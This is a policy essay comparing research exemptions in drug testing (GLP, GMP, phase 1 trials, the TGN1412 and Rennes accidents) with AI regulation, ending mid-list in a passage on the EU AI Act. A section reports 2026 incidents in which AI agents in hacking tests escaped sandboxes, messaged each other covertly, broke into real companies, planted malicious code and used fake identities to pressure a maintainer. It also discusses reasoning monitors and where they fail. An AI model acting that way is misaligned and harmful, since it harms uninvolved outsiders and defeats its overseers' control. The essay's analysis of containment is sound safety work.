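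Tyl's reply is a fair defence of large, standardised studies, but it mostly defends the test guidelines rather than GLP. It also doesn't justify discounting an academic study merely because it lacked GLP records. The argument by Myers and colleagues has a weakness too. Independent replication is a good test of a finding only if laboratories also publish their failures, and the cancer project suggests that many published findings would not replicate.

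US agencies then tried to settle the matter with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. The FDA ran a large GLP study in rats and shared animals and tissue from it with academic laboratories, which used their own methods. The design was sensible because both sides would study animals raised and dosed in the same way. But in 2018 the FDA concluded that the results supported its view that current uses were safe, while several of the academic scientists thought their data showed harm at low doses.

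In 2023, EFSA cut the amount of BPA it considers safe to eat each day by a factor of 20,000, largely because of immune effects in an academic study of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency disagreed with its method, so the scientific question is still partly open. But EFSA had clearly stopped setting academic evidence aside because it didn't follow GLP.

Critics also point out that GLP has not ended fraud. In 1991, the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for falsifying pesticide data, years after the agency's own GLP standards took effect. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry-funded testing, cites IBT and Craven as evidence that contract laboratories have a motive to produce the results their clients want. GLP does not remove that motive, because the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory.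 The Craven case shows that GLP can fail to prevent fraud, but not how often it does. GLP probably made the fraud easier to prove, because it required the laboratory to keep raw data.

### Changes to GLP in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has been trying for a decade to modernise the rule. *FDA Proposes New Rule to Overhaul Regulations for Nonclinical Studies* (Brennan, 2016) describes a 142-page proposal for a "GLP Quality System", which would give managers more responsibilities and require more written procedures. According to RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory staff, the government's regulatory agenda again listed such a rule in August 2026, but it was still only a proposal. The clause defining GLP's scope has not changed since 1999, as the eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope* (1978) shows.

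The kinds of study that companies submit are changing faster. A 2022 law made clear that data from non-animal tests may be enough to support a human trial. In 2025 the FDA published draft advice on reducing or dropping long-term monkey studies for some antibody drugs, according to its *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* page. In March 2026 it published a broader draft guide to alternatives to animal testing, including cell tests and computer models. FDA officials described the guide as part of a move away from animal testing as the default.

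GLP still applies when a company tests on cells instead of rats. The rule has always covered in vitro experiments, and its definition of a test system includes parts of animals, plants and microorganisms. A computer model that predicts toxicity is a harder case. The model is not an organism or part of one, so on a plain reading its predictions are not laboratory studies under GLP, even if the FDA relies on them to decide whether a drug is safe to give to people. A rule that applied to any evidence the FDA relies on for that decision would cover them.

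The 2026 draft partly fills this gap in another way. According to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026), it asks companies to state what decision a new method will inform, show that the method is relevant to human biology, describe its technical performance and show that it suits its purpose. These points concern whether a method gives the right answer, which GLP largely leaves to the FDA's reviewers. But the draft is not binding, and a well-validated model can still produce a false result if someone enters the wrong data and keeps no record of it.

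## From the laboratory to the first human trials

US law forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug from one state to another, so almost every American trial of a new medicine needs an exemption, which a company gets by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). Congress told the FDA to write rules exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts, according to the FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Investigational New Drugs* (2008). The exemption depends on the drug's purpose, much as the lighter rules for research reactors depend on the reactor's purpose. But the conditions are much stricter than those for discovery research, because people are about to take the drug.

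### Who can stop a first trial

Besides the results of GLP studies, an IND contains a trial plan, or protocol, which specifies who can take part, what doses they will receive and how staff will monitor them. The manufacturing section describes what is in the drug, who makes it and how they test it. For an injection, FDA also asks in *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations* for information on sterility, stray particles and endotoxins, which are bacterial fragments that can cause fever.

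The company does not need a licence from the FDA and can start the trial if the agency's 30-day review ends without a clinical hold. The agency can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. Uncertainty about a drug's risk can therefore be enough to stop a first trial, although it was not enough to take naproxen off the market.

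An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also agree to the trial. It can approve a protocol, require changes or reject it, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. Some boards belong to universities or hospitals, and others are private companies. Volunteers must give informed consent, and the company must tell them that a new drug may carry unknown risks.

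### How the requirements grow with the number of people exposed

Phase 1 proceeds in steps. In a typical design, the first group has about eight volunteers, two of whom take a placebo while the rest take a low dose. If they stay well, another group receives a higher dose. Later groups take the drug every day for a week or more. AI developers do something similar when they give a new model to a few testers before releasing it to the public.

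The company's obligations increase when it moves on to larger trials:

| | Phase 1 | Phases 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People in a trial | Usually no more than 80 | Hundreds, then often thousands |
| Focus of the FDA's review | Volunteers' safety | Safety, and whether the trial can show that the drug works |
| Repeated dosing in animals | Usually at least two weeks, and as long as the trial | Up to six months in rodents and nine in other animals |
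| Manufacturing rules | A general duty in the statute | The statute and, in most cases, detailed regulations |

In the second row, the reliance criterion applies as well as the exposure criterion. A badly designed phase 1 trial mostly wastes the company's money, provided the volunteers are safe. Phases 2 and 3 produce the evidence for approving the drug, so from phase 2 the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet the trial's aims.

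### GMP and the phase 1 exemption

Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a factory can test only a sample of each batch. Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) deals with this by controlling the process. The US regulations include rules on equipment, ingredients, records and packaging. They also require validation, which means showing that the process reliably gives the same product. By statute, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow GMP, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the drug itself.

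When the FDA issued the regulations in 1978, it applied them to experimental drugs too. It said it was considering separate rules for drugs in research, but it never issued any. Instead, it exempted most phase 1 drugs from the detailed regulations in a rule that took effect on 15 September 2008.

The reasoning was that the regulations suited factories better than laboratories. A company might make one small batch for a first trial and then change the recipe because of the results. Validating a process it may never use again would be largely wasted work. Requirements to rotate stocks of containers, or to keep packaging and production in separate areas, also made little sense for a few hundred capsules.

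The statute still requires good manufacturing practice for these drugs, and the IND must describe how the company makes them. The FDA can still hold or terminate a trial over poor manufacturing, seize the drug or ask a court to stop production. Alongside the rule, the agency published guidance on how to meet the statutory duty, but companies may use another approach if it protects volunteers just as well.

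The exemption ends once the company has made the drug available for a phase 2 or 3 trial, or once the drug is lawfully on the market. Any later phase 1 trial of the same product by that company must use material made under the full regulations, however small or short the trial. This can look odd, because a company could give a new drug to 80 people under the exemption but would need full compliance to give an approved one to ten. But by then the company should have a settled manufacturing process, and the FDA treats the move to phase 2 as evidence that it intends to expose more people. The boundary is also easy to check, unlike the share of a reactor's costs that goes towards sales.

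### The version the FDA withdrew

The FDA had first tried to make this change in January 2006, by issuing a final rule without first inviting the usual comments. It called the exemption "noncontroversial" in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulation and Investigational New Drugs* (2006) and said it expected no significant objections. The public had until 3 April to object. On 13 March, six volunteers in a London drug trial became critically ill. The FDA received about 14 comments, several of them seriously critical, and withdrew the rule in May. Two years later, it issued a final version that was much the same.

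One critic cited the London trial and two earlier American deaths as reasons to keep the regulations. The FDA replied that investigators had found no evidence that manufacturing caused any of the three accidents. It also had not reviewed two of the trials, including the London one, because nobody had filed an IND for them. This is a good answer to the claim that these accidents justified stricter manufacturing rules, but it doesn't show that laxer rules are safe, since a contaminated injection could hurt volunteers in a different way.

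Other critics said the FDA was relying on assumptions rather than on inspection results or reports of harm. The agency answered that it was relying on its knowledge and experience, but cited no figures on manufacturing problems in phase 1 trials. Another comment pointed to a gap between the two sets of quality rules. GLP requires a quality assurance unit for animal safety studies, and the GMP regulations require a quality control unit for phases 2 and 3, but a phase 1 manufacturer could go without a separate unit. The FDA said its guidance described what checks should be done, regardless of who did them.

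One commenter argued that high standards keep out people who can't or won't make drugs properly. That is a reasonable defence of strict rules in general, but it is weaker here because an incompetent manufacturer still has to get an IND past the FDA's reviewers. However, they mainly see what the company chooses to write down, and critics doubted that the agency had enough staff to check the manufacturing itself.

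In 2006 the FDA estimated that the exemption would affect about 255 INDs a year, at a net cost of about $4,000 a year in paperwork and training. Large manufacturers would save about $1,440 in staff time on each of 90 INDs. Smaller laboratories would spend about $810 more on each of the other 165, because they had less experience of GMP and would need to write procedures and train people. The estimate leaves out any time saved in getting to a trial and any savings on ingredient testing, which could cost up to $1,200 per component. The case for the exemption therefore depended mostly on those omitted benefits.

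### How the European Union treats trial medicines

The European Union (EU) has no general exemption for phase 1. A company that makes trial medicines there needs a manufacturing authorisation and must follow GMP from the first human trial. A "qualified person", an expert named in the authorisation, must certify each batch before volunteers receive it. The exceptions are narrow, such as one for hospitals that prepare certain radioactive diagnostic products.

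In practice, European rules may differ less from American ones than the written requirements suggest. European GMP rules for trial medicines don't expect a company to validate an early process as fully as a commercial one. European regulators kept the duty to validate but graded it, much as the IAEA grades its requirements for research reactors, whereas the FDA removed the detailed regulations and relied on a general duty. A European company has a clearer rule to follow, and the qualified person, who is personally responsible, checks its work.

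Both of the best-known recent disasters in phase 1 trials happened under the European system.

### TGN1412 in London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells, and could activate those cells without the second signal they normally need. The contractor Parexel ran the drug's first human trial at Northwick Park Hospital.

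Of the eight healthy men who took part, six received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight and two received a placebo. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they had dosed everyone before they could see how the first man would react. Within about 90 minutes, the six men given the drug developed symptoms such as headache, nausea and fever. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that cause inflammation. Within about 16 hours, all six were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

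The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, found no contamination and no errors in how the drug was made, diluted or administered. It concluded that the likely cause was a biological effect in humans that the earlier tests had not predicted. Its inspectors found some faults in how Parexel ran the trial, including gaps in its records, but did not think these had caused the reaction.

The starting dose of TGN1412 looked cautious by the standards of the time. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times the 0.1 milligrams per kilogram that the men received. Developers usually took the highest dose that did no harm in animals, adjusted it for body size and divided by at least ten. This method gave 1.6 milligrams per kilogram for TGN1412, and TeGenero started at a sixteenth of that.

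An expert group that the British government set up under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended looking also at what the drug does to its target. Suppose *C* is the drug's concentration in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half its targets. A simple estimate of the share it occupies is then:

share occupied = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

For TGN1412, *K* was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre, so the drug would have occupied roughly 19 / 20.9, or 91%, of its targets. The first six people to receive the drug therefore got close to its maximum effect. Occupying only 10% of the targets would have required a concentration of about 0.21 nanomoles per litre, and so a dose about 90 times smaller.

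The tests in monkeys had made the drug look safer than it was. British researchers later found that one type of T cell carries CD28 in humans but not in those monkeys, so the drug could not have activated those cells in the tests.

The London trial did so much harm because the starting dose was high and six men received it almost at once. The drug itself was not too dangerous to test. A Russian company later restarted human trials at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it slowly, without causing another cytokine storm.

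### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, 2016

The Portuguese company Bial developed the oral drug BIA 10-2474, mainly to treat pain. It blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis. A contractor, Biotrial, tested it in Rennes, France.

Ninety healthy volunteers took the drug. The first 84 received a single dose of 0.25 to 100 milligrams or up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, and none had a serious reaction. On 6 January 2016, six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. One became ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man was soon brain-dead and died on 17 January. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and some still had problems with memory or balance when their doctors described the cases later that year.

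An expert committee of the French medicines agency found no sign that a manufacturing fault was to blame. Bial had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, and the committee thought nothing in the results pointed to what happened in Rennes. It suspected that at high doses the drug also blocked other enzymes in the brain. Laboratory work published in 2017 supported this suspicion. It showed that BIA 10-2474 affected several enzymes that a more selective drug did not, but it could not prove that this caused the injuries.

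The committee criticised how far and how fast the doses had risen, rather than the starting dose, which had been the problem in London. It estimated that 50 milligrams was 10 to 40 times the dose needed to block FAAH completely, so there was little to learn from testing it. The daily dose had doubled at each earlier step, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20 milligrams, but the last step multiplied it by 2.5, to 50 milligrams.

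French health inspectors found that the authorities had approved the trial in line with the rules. But they faulted Biotrial for giving the remaining men another dose before finding out what was wrong with the first man to fall ill, and for not telling them that he was in hospital. They also said the companies had been slow to alert the regulator. The companies could have avoided these failures without knowing anything about the drug's effects on the brain.

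GMP was unlikely to prevent either accident. It helps ensure that volunteers receive the intended molecule, but it does not show what that molecule will do in a human body. GLP has a similar limit, as the dispute over BPA suggested, so a well-made drug with accurate animal data can still harm a volunteer.

Such accidents are rare. Emanuel and colleagues (2015) reviewed 394 phase 1 trials at Pfizer's research units, with about 11,000 healthy volunteers, and found 34 serious adverse events and no deaths. Those figures come from one large, experienced company, and the risk could be much higher than average for drugs that act in new ways.

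### What regulators changed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, after the London trial. It revised the guideline in 2017, after Rennes, to cover repeated doses and protocols that combine several stages. The revised version took effect in February 2018. Its main recommendations are about how quickly a company should expose people to a drug it does not yet understand:

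- **Starting dose.** The company should consider the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), as well as the highest safe dose in animals.
- **First volunteer.** One person should normally take the drug, and another a placebo, before the rest of the group. Staff should wait long enough to see a reaction.
- **Later doses.** The company should review results from each group before dosing the next, take smaller steps when the effects could rise steeply, and set a maximum dose in advance. It should usually not go beyond the dose that fully blocks the target without a good reason.
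- **Stopping rules.** Dosing should stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe ones.

In London, waiting after dosing the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five. Waiting would have helped in Rennes only if staff had waited at least five days, because the illness took that long to appear. The limit on the maximum dose would probably have prevented the Rennes accident, and a stopping rule would at least have spared five men their sixth dose.

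These recommendations work even if nobody has identified the danger in advance. The NRC can assign a research reactor to a tier by calculating its worst accident, because engineers mostly understand how small reactors behave. No similar calculation was possible for TGN1412. When a regulator can't estimate the worst outcome, it can still limit how many people are exposed before the first results come in.

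Starting at a very low dose also has drawbacks. HESI's *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL*, a commentary from a working group on the safety of immune drugs, credits MABEL with making trials safer but notes that starting so low can prolong dose escalation. This matters most in cancer trials, where early participants are usually patients and may receive too little of the drug to benefit. The working group recommends combining several methods of choosing a dose rather than always using the most conservative one.

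### US changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been trying to shorten the path to a first trial. In June 2026 HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, citing competition from China, whose share of the world's phase 1 trials overtook the American share in 2021. A phase 1 trial that can take up to two years in the United States takes nine months in China, according to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026).

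The delay seems to come mainly from the steps before and after the FDA's 30-day review, since HHS says that wait is comparable to those in China and Australia. Companies that ask to meet with the FDA before filing an IND submit it an average of 380 days after the request. After the 30 days, ethics review and contract negotiations can add as much as 13 months. HHS says some ethics boards wait for the FDA to finish before they start, and a trial at dozens of hospitals may need dozens of reviews of the same protocol. The FDA is considering a rule that would require one board to cover all the sites, as existing policy does for most federally funded research.

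Companies also cause delays by doing more work than the FDA requires. They fear a clinical hold, so they submit data that the agency would accept later. In June the FDA updated its website to list what companies can leave out for a first trial. For ordinary chemical drugs, FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications* says a company generally need not validate its analytical methods, establish a shelf life or choose the final form of the product. For a seven-day trial, the company can submit correspondingly little evidence that the drug stays stable. The same table cites the 2008 exemption, which remains in force.

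FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months in this way. That may be true for companies that have been doing far more than the rules require, but it is probably too high for those that already understood the rules. Critics of the phase 1 exemption had predicted this problem. They warned that replacing detailed regulations with a general duty would leave companies guessing and slow them down, and lighter rules do save little time if companies don't trust the regulator to apply them.

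The FDA has also continued to move away from animal studies, issuing draft guidance on some cancer drugs in May 2026. The London trial somewhat supports this, because the monkeys were a poor guide to human immune cells. But the trial doesn't show that cell tests or computer models would do better with the next unfamiliar drug, and animal tests do catch many toxic compounds before anyone takes them.

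One of the computer methods is aimed at the kind of drug that caused the London accident. In June the FDA published draft guidance on using models of the body's response to estimate a MABEL starting dose. The agency wants to rely less on animal toxicity studies to choose first doses (Eglovitch, 2026, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*). It thinks the models may be particularly useful for drugs that activate T cells or trigger cytokine release (AABB, 2026, *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development*). The guidance is not binding, and a model can be wrong if it leaves out something important about human cells.

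In September the FDA opened applications for a pilot in which universities, contract research companies and other outside institutions help drug companies prepare INDs. FDA staff will review parts of an IND as they arrive instead of waiting for the whole. FDA (2026) says this should reveal problems earlier and so reduce the risk of a hold during the 30 days. The agency keeps the final decision, but the institutions will both help prepare an IND and make recommendations on it, which could make it harder for them to be critical. Industry groups asked the FDA to clarify the institutions' role, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*.

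The largest change, ending the traditional system of phased trials, is still only an idea. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reported on 1 October that HHS was considering it. The day before, HHS (2026) had launched a programme called SURPASS to change how researchers design and run trials. A continuous trial could still limit early exposure by starting with one volunteer and expanding as results came in. But the manufacturing exemption now ends when a drug becomes available for phase 2, so the FDA would need another way to decide when to end it. The obvious one would be the number of people taking the drug.

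## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers found that some of their models, instructed to attack made-up targets during tests, had broken into real companies' systems instead. A drug company decides when the first volunteer will take a new compound, but nobody had decided that these models should reach outsiders.

All the main incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, which help developers choose safeguards for a model. In a common version called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of data on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, often for many hours without human help. It usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting real systems. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to measure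 the most it can do.

The fullest accounts come from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A research model never intended for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, launched that month | Three versions of Claude, in tests it runs before release, and an internal research model | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers can't buy |
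| Closed environment intended? | Yes | Yes | No, agents had internet access |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and third parties in a fourth | A software maintainer and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| How they found out | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself | Anthropic told them, and the first two it reached had noticed nothing | The maintainer spotted malicious code, and AISI and GitHub later notified users |

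### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's problem began in training, before the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs in May and June were often supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff who responded repaired the affected system without understanding the outage's significance, and testing resumed. Similarly, the logs at NIST's research reactor contained warnings before its fuel melted.

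By 8 July, agents stuck on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym were exchanging messages again. They reached the internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. According to the blogger Willison, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model had caused it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the breach the next day.

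The research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release that model and has since restricted access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, presents it as the company's new flagship. A rule that applied only from release would therefore have covered Sol but not the research model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

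OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as severe.

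- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
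- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not contact the victims until 27 July. The fourth went undiscovered for about seven months. A company that relies on outsiders to notice such intrusions could easily miss them.

The contractor Irregular had built all four test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* that OpenAI had also disclosed a case in which an error by Irregular connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and Irregular called this the "exact same" environment problem, according to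 The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

One contractor, Irregular, made an error in setting up tests that affected at least three developers. Drug and pesticide makers depended on Industrial Bio-Test in a similar way, although its staff had made up data.

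### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's test was different because the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute wanted to know what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

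| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

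AISI and OpenAI give different accounts of what the agents had been told. AISI says it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet in this way. According to Cai, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that both of Sol's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt forbade. The prompts may have varied between runs, but testers should be able to say exactly what they prohibited.

### Setup errors and model behaviour

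Each organisation blames both its own arrangements and the models:

| | Problems with the setup | Problems with the models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Missing safeguards, flaws in the sandbox and a poor response to early warnings | Cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals |
| Anthropic | An unnoticed internet connection and no live monitoring | Biased reasoning about whether targets were real, and recklessness |
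| AISI | Open internet access, no purpose-built monitoring and some faulty task instructions | Persistence, including deception that nobody had requested |

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened. The test setup and the tasks both contributed. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

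In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. Anthropic changed its mind in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

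Its reason was experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, which made its original decision to stop look less reassuring.

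AISI's researchers found much the same in their own incident (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every trial when it resumed the task. When its notes included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Most of the other models the researchers tested also attacked in situations where the models themselves described attacking as harmful.

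These trials were simulations, so a model that treated its surroundings as fake was sometimes right. The trials are therefore an uncertain guide to how often a model would attack real people, but they make it hard to attribute the original incidents to setup errors alone. Cai reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, thought the deception in AISI's test suggested that Anthropic has less control over its models than it believes.

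Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as planned. A regulator could check in advance that an environment is offline, but it would have more trouble predicting a model's behaviour, since Anthropic's own checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

### Containment as a condition for research

The purpose criterion would put all these tests in a light tier. The case is especially strong for AISI's test, because the government institute was looking for dangers before the public encountered them. Yet the test reached members of the public who had not agreed to take part. A model that its developer has not yet deployed is therefore not necessarily contained.

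The exposure criterion works for drugs partly because a compound reaches trial volunteers only if a company decides to test it on people, so the FDA can wait for the company to file an IND before reviewing the risk to them. An AI agent with a route to the internet can affect outsiders without any such decision by its developer. For AI, the criterion would have to depend on what the environment allows a model to do, and models would have to be contained to qualify for lighter research rules. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

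Such a condition would have been easy to apply to AISI's test, because the plan included open internet access. Checking the connections beforehand would probably have caught Irregular's error. OpenAI's case is much harder. The company had tested its sandbox, and an inspector might well have approved it, but the models got out through software flaws that were unknown at the time.

Whether containment is adequate depends on how capable the model is. An environment that was adequate for last year's model may not contain a newer one, and AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. As with TGN1412, nobody could have calculated the worst outcome in advance, because it depended on which unknown flaws OpenAI's models would find.

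One response is to add monitoring that can stop a run when the sandbox fails. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule depends on a model's capability, so it applies even to models that OpenAI will never release. But Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the targets as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

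Strict containment also makes tests less realistic. UK AISI simulated every action when it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Nobody outside could be harmed, but Järviniemi and colleagues later left Astra out of some of their results because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. AISI now requires itself to justify giving a model internet access during a test. A sensible rule might also permit access on that condition, but treat the test as exposing the public.

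Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose incidents. The disclosure duties would matter most to victims who have not noticed a break-in.

### How far the evidence goes

Tests of hacking ability are unusual because the tester tells the model to attack something. A model told to summarise a contract has much less reason to break into a company's systems. OpenAI's case weakens this argument slightly, because its agents were already getting around restrictions during training.

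The incidents happened without safeguards that the companies use in released products. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. These results suggest that ordinary customers face less danger than the incidents imply, but they are less reassuring about research, where developers often have good reasons to remove the same safeguards.

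Most runs caused no incident. In AISI's test, 112 of 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's first review found incidents in about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's figure probably understates the risk when models have internet access, because many of its environments were properly sealed. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs there, though all of those runs were on a single difficult challenge.

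The incidents also involved some of the most capable models of their time. They are a good reason to contain research on such models, but little evidence that experiments on small models need the same precautions.

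## The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts much AI research entirely, whereas nuclear regulators apply lighter requirements to research reactors. After AI models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, European officials and lawyers began arguing over whether the exemption covered those tests.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. The heaviest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those that help diagnose patients. The rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as models with systemic risk, have extra duties. The Act identifies these models partly by whether their training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose models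 through its AI Office.

### The two exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for research, which makes the system exempt. If a company builds a similar system to diagnose patients and a university buys it only for research, the exemption does not apply, because the company developed it for another purpose. It is unclear whether the exemption applies if developers start with a medical product and later decide to use it only for research.

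Article 2(6) applies a strict version of the purpose criterion, since a single commercial use ends an AI model's exemption. An American research reactor, by contrast, can keep its research licence while devoting most of its annual costs to sales.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The purpose can be entirely commercial, so a company could spend years developing a product under this exemption, as long as it obeys other EU law and does not test the product in real-world conditions. Article 2(8) is closer to the exposure criterion, with sale or use as a proxy for contact with the public.

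Testing in real-world conditions means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act does not define the term "real-world conditions" on its own. They imagine a device that listens to conversations in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, without showing the doctors anything. This may count as real-world testing if the system is meant to support diagnosis, but it may not if the developer is only checking that the data arrive properly.

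Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that uploading a model to a public platform may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Academic conferences encourage researchers to share models this way. A university group that publishes a modest general-purpose model could therefore acquire duties that a company avoids by keeping a much stronger one in-house. Market placement requires a commercial activity, which academic publishing arguably is not, but Wernick and Meding think EU law interprets that phrase broadly.

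### Recitals 25 and 97

EU laws begin with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them. Recital 25, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product is in service or on the market. The Act still covers other AI systems that people use as research tools, such as a commercial chatbot that a chemist uses.

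Recital 97 deals with general-purpose models. It contains several statements that are hard to reconcile, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* shows:

- Developers' duties apply once they place a model on the market.
- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a developer's own model in purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights.
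- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before market placement.

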